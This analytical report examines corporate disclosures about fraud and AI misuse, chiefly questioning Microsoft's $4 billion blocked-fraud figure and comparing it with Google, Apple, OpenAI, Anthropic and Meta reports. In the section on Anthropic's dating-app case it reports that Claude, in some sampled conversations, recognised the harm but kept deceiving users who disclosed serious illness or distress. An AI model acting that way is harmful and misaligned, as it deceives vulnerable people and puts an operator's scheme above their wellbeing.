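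The claim also appears in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, which researchers use. Its *Incident 1037* describes the $4 billion as "fraud attempts linked to AI-enhanced scams". The entry's sources are Issue 9 and four news stories about that issue, so it adds no independent evidence for the link.

The entry has other problems. Its title refers to a "Global AI-Driven Fraud Surge", but Issue 9 has no total for the previous year, so it can't show a rise. The incident date is 16 April 2025, the day Microsoft published the report. The entry lists Quick Assist among the "alleged implicated AI systems", although it is not an AI system. Anyone who counts entries in the database will count a year of blocked fraud as a single AI incident, even though the method used in most of that fraud is unknown.

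In the October 2025 *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft repeated the $4 billion figure and added that many of the frauds were "likely aided by AI content". A graphic on the same page omits "likely" and reads "many AI-enabled". The total and the twelve-month period were the same as in April, and Microsoft cited no new analysis, though it may have done one internally. "Many" could describe 5% or 60% of a large number of frauds, and because it refers to the number of frauds, it doesn't indicate how much of the money they represent.

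Microsoft has since used the AI label inconsistently. The later infographic describes the $4 billion as the "value of fraud schemes blocked" and doesn't mention AI next to the figure. On a web page summarising the *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft lists both headline numbers under the theme that attackers are turning to AI and presents them as a sign of the scale of defence required.

Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report*, published on 1 October 2026, covers July 2025 to June 2026. It updates several of Microsoft's regular statistics. For example, the number of emails Microsoft screens each day rose from 5 billion to 5.2 billion, and the number of identity risk detections it analyses fell from 38 million to 31 million. The key figures on the report's web page include voice phishing and business email impersonation, but not the value of blocked fraud or the number of bot sign-ups.

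## How does the report compare with what other companies disclose about misuse?

Issue 9 mixes two types of misuse disclosure that most companies publish separately. Companies that run large platforms, such as Google and Apple, publish totals for what they blocked. AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, publish case reports describing who misused a model and how. Microsoft's main figures are platform totals, but its argument is about criminals' use of AI, for which case reports are much better evidence.

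### Platform totals

According to Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report*, the company blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads that year. It removed 602 million ads, equal to about 7% of that total, under the policies most closely associated with scams. Many of the others broke rules on, for example, trademarks or personalised advertising. Microsoft gives no such breakdown for its $4 billion figure.

Google suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts in 2025, down from 39.2 million in 2024, according to PPC Land. Google attributes the fall to more precise enforcement and says it cut incorrect suspensions by 80%. It doesn't say how many suspensions had been incorrect, so it's unclear how much of the fall this explains. Totals like these depend on how a company enforces its rules as well as on what criminals do.

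Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) is closer to Issue 9, because it covers both payments and fake accounts. Apple rejected 1.1 billion fraudulent attempts to create customer accounts in 2025. That is about a thirteenth of the sign-ups Microsoft says it blocks in a year, though the two companies may count attempts differently. Apple also deactivated 40.4 million existing customer accounts for fraud and abuse, which gives some idea of how many got past the first check, but Issue 9 has no equivalent figure.

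Apple calls the $2.2 billion "potentially fraudulent" in its headline but drops "potentially" in a later section. Readers can still compare the figure with the $2 billion for 2024 given in IBTimes UK's *Apple's App Store released its annual report*.

Google and Apple mainly describe AI as a tool they use to catch fraud. Apple adds that AI development tools have led to a surge in app submissions. Neither company presents its total as a measure of AI-enabled fraud, though many readers took Microsoft's $4 billion as one.

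### Case reports from AI developers

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on 31 July, describes a network of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Cambodia. The scammers ran romance, investment and gambling schemes, and posed as law enforcement to demand payment of made-up fines. They used ChatGPT to create fake personas, write and translate messages to targets, and make images of forged passports and a cryptocurrency trading screen.

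They used it for office work too, such as keeping records of workers' debts and fines. Some conversations referred to detention and escape attempts, and OpenAI warns that people who conduct scams can themselves be victims of exploitation. The network also used AI to make adverts for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and work permits. These are real examples of AI-made job adverts, which Issue 9 lacks, but they were apparently meant to recruit people for scam work, not to defraud applicants.

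OpenAI began its investigation after a lead from WhatsApp, which could see a different part of the scam. OpenAI knows much less about the harm. Based on the scammers' messages, it thinks they may have interacted with hundreds of targets. Some messages mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026) reports a larger estimate from an earlier OpenAI case, in which a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men likely defrauded hundreds of victims a month.

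Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes another case involving dating. A Chinese app studio used Claude, Anthropic's model, to build more than 20 dating apps and run most of the profiles on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media so that the apps seemed genuine. Users had a limited number of messages and matches and bought more with in-app coins.

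Anthropic doesn't say how it found the network or how much money users lost. It does explain that the scam was hard to recognise because the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the payments. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued in character.

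The case also shows that app-store totals can be incomplete. The developers hid features during Apple's and Google's reviews and could send payments to outside processors. Apple's total of blocked transactions presumably excludes payments that never pass through its systems.

An AI developer can read the prompts but seldom sees what the victim pays, and a platform that sees the fake account or the payment attempt seldom knows how the criminal made the content. Google has access to both types of evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Google's Gemini models, break-ins investigated by its security firm Mandiant, and the group's own research. Another edition, listed on Google's *Threat Intelligence* page, covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. Covering more than one source is useful because, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses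 of AI* (2026) points out, threat activity seldom stays on one platform and sometimes involves several AI models.

Case reports are a poor guide to how common misuse is. Anthropic says it publishes its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Developers can also publish totals. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that figure leaves out everyone it didn't catch.

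The table compares Issue 9 with the two platform totals and the two scam cases.

| Disclosure | What it counts | Does it show that criminals used AI? | Does it describe cases? | Can an outsider check it? | What the publisher sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Issue 9 | Fraud attempts in dollars, bot sign-ups, partner applications | No | One named group, with no AI observed | No | AI, cloud services, security software |
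| Google, ads | Blocked ads and suspended accounts | No | No | No | Advertising, AI, cloud services |
| Apple, App Store | Blocked payments, accounts and apps | No | No | No | Devices, apps and services |
| OpenAI, Cambodia | Possible targets, roughly | Yes, with sample images | Yes | Very little | AI |
| Anthropic, dating apps | AI personas, messages and people contacted | Yes | Yes | Partly, from the names of apps and websites | AI |

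### Microsoft's own case reports

Like Google, Microsoft sells AI services and also runs the email, browser and account systems that criminals attack, so it could look for fraud both in the use of its AI and in attacks on its customers. But Issue 9 doesn't disclose whether anyone used Microsoft's own AI to commit fraud.

Microsoft had already shown that it could investigate abuse of its AI services. In February 2025, two months before Issue 9, it publicly named several people it accused of belonging to a network called Storm-2139. Microsoft said the network had gained unlawful access to customers' accounts for generative AI services, including Microsoft's, and resold that access. Buyers could use it to make harmful content, such as nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. This abuse differs from the scams in Issue 9, so the case doesn't show that fraudsters used Microsoft's AI. Microsoft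 may be alluding to such cases in Issue 9 when it mentions applying lessons from past actions to people who abuse generative AI, but it gives no details.

In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a more recent case that is closer to the subject of Issue 9. Between 3 and 5 August, criminals sent more than a million emails, 88% of them to users in the United States. They posed as the recipient's chief executive or another senior manager and asked the accounts department to pay an invoice of nearly $50,000. Below the request was a fake invoice from ServiceNow, a software company, followed by an invented conversation in which the executive and ServiceNow's president discussed the purchase. The criminals had registered a lookalike ServiceNow domain on 31 July.

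Microsoft's evidence that AI was used comes mostly from the code behind the emails. The code had long comments explaining each section, labelled sections and a very uniform structure, as AI-written code often does. Microsoft also mentions em dashes and banners made of equals signs, which are much weaker evidence because people use both. Microsoft acknowledges that it can't tell from these signs how much of the content AI generated.

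This caution is justified because the evidence suggests that AI helped build the template but doesn't show that AI tailored the message to each company. Details such as the company's name changed from one target to the next, but ordinary mail-merge software can do that, and the invoice numbers and story stayed largely the same. One subject line also contained the misspelling "ACH Parment" (ACH is an American system for bank transfers), which suggests that a person typed at least part of the text. In its introduction, Microsoft goes further than this evidence supports by saying that AI has enabled criminals to create emails tailored to their recipients.

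Microsoft doesn't say which AI tool the criminals used, and it probably couldn't tell from the emails alone. It also doesn't report losses or how many messages reached an inbox. The amount requested would be a very poor substitute for losses, since a million requests for nearly $50,000 add up to almost $50 billion, about twelve times the value Microsoft put on a year of fraud attempts in Issue 9.

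Even so, this is better evidence of AI-enabled fraud than anything in Issue 9. Microsoft shows samples of the code and explains what the samples can't prove. It also lists the domains and sender addresses, so other companies can search their own records for the campaign.

### Are these reports marketing?

Issue 9 is partly marketing. Microsoft recommends its own products throughout, including some that have little to do with the fraud it is discussing. In the section on fake shops, for example, it promotes Defender for Cloud, which can help a company protect cloud resources such as virtual machines but won't stop a shopper from paying a fake shop.

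The invoice-fraud case has a similar slant. Microsoft recommends email filters, several of its security products and Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security staff. It doesn't recommend calling the executive on a known number before paying, a step that costs almost nothing and would work whether or not AI wrote the email. In the story Bissell told about a deepfaked chief executive, the attempt failed because the finance team checked back.

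The other companies have commercial interests as well. Apple's fraud figures support its case for controlling which apps people can install, and Apple published them while that control was under unusually close scrutiny, as IBTimes UK notes. An AI developer's account of how criminals used its model can also advertise how capable the model is.

A disclosure can be true even when the company has a commercial motive for publishing it, and some of these reports contain unwelcome news for the publisher. heise online's *Threat report* described Anthropic's August 2025 account of its own products' effects as surprisingly blunt. Anthropic also admitted that Claude kept deceiving people who had disclosed serious illness.

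Companies can also reply that nobody else has the data, which is largely true. Only Microsoft can see all the sign-ups it blocks, and Anthropic argues that AI providers can see threats that even governments can't. If these companies published nothing, the public would know much less. But Microsoft also has good reason to explain its figures more fully, because outsiders can't collect the data themselves.

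The risk of helping criminals is another defence of brief reports, but it doesn't justify most of the gaps in Issue 9. Scammers could use a company's exact detection rules to avoid being caught, and Anthropic gave some information about the dating apps only to Apple and Google. But a criminal would learn little from the share of the $4 billion that came from stolen cards, or from the number of honest customers Microsoft blocked by mistake.

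### What voluntary totals can leave out

Internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, show how much a company may know about misuse without publishing it. Reuters reported on the documents in November 2025, in an article reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It also estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from such ads.

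Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave a "selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and said Meta had later found the true figure to be lower, but declined to give it. Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025.

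The 134 million and the 15 billion aren't directly comparable, since Meta can show one ad to many people. But the public total doesn't show how many scam ads people still saw or how much Meta earned from them. According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only when its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged suspected scammers below that threshold higher prices, which Stone said was meant to make them less competitive in ad auctions.

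A company's total also depends on what its rules define as a scam. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its policies. The others included job ads from people falsely claiming to represent large technology companies, similar to the job fraud in Issue 9. Meta's total would have left out most of the police's examples even if it had removed every ad that broke its rules.

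None of this shows that Microsoft has similar figures. But Microsoft also sells advertising. Issue 9 warns that many scam sites spread through social media ads, but it doesn't say how many scam ads ran on Microsoft's own network or estimate how much fraud of any type got past the company's defences.

No law seems to require Microsoft to publish a figure like its $4 billion total for blocked fraud, or to have it audited. The closest is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines, including LinkedIn and Bing, to report regularly on their content moderation, with error rates for automated systems, and to pay for a yearly independent audit. These rules would cover the removal of a fake job advert on LinkedIn, but they don't require a dollar total.

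Regulators can also measure fraud by victims' losses. Reuters cites a British regulator's finding that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payments-related scam losses in 2023, more than twice the share of all other social platforms combined. This kind of figure includes scams that a platform failed to stop, but it doesn't show whether the scammers used AI.
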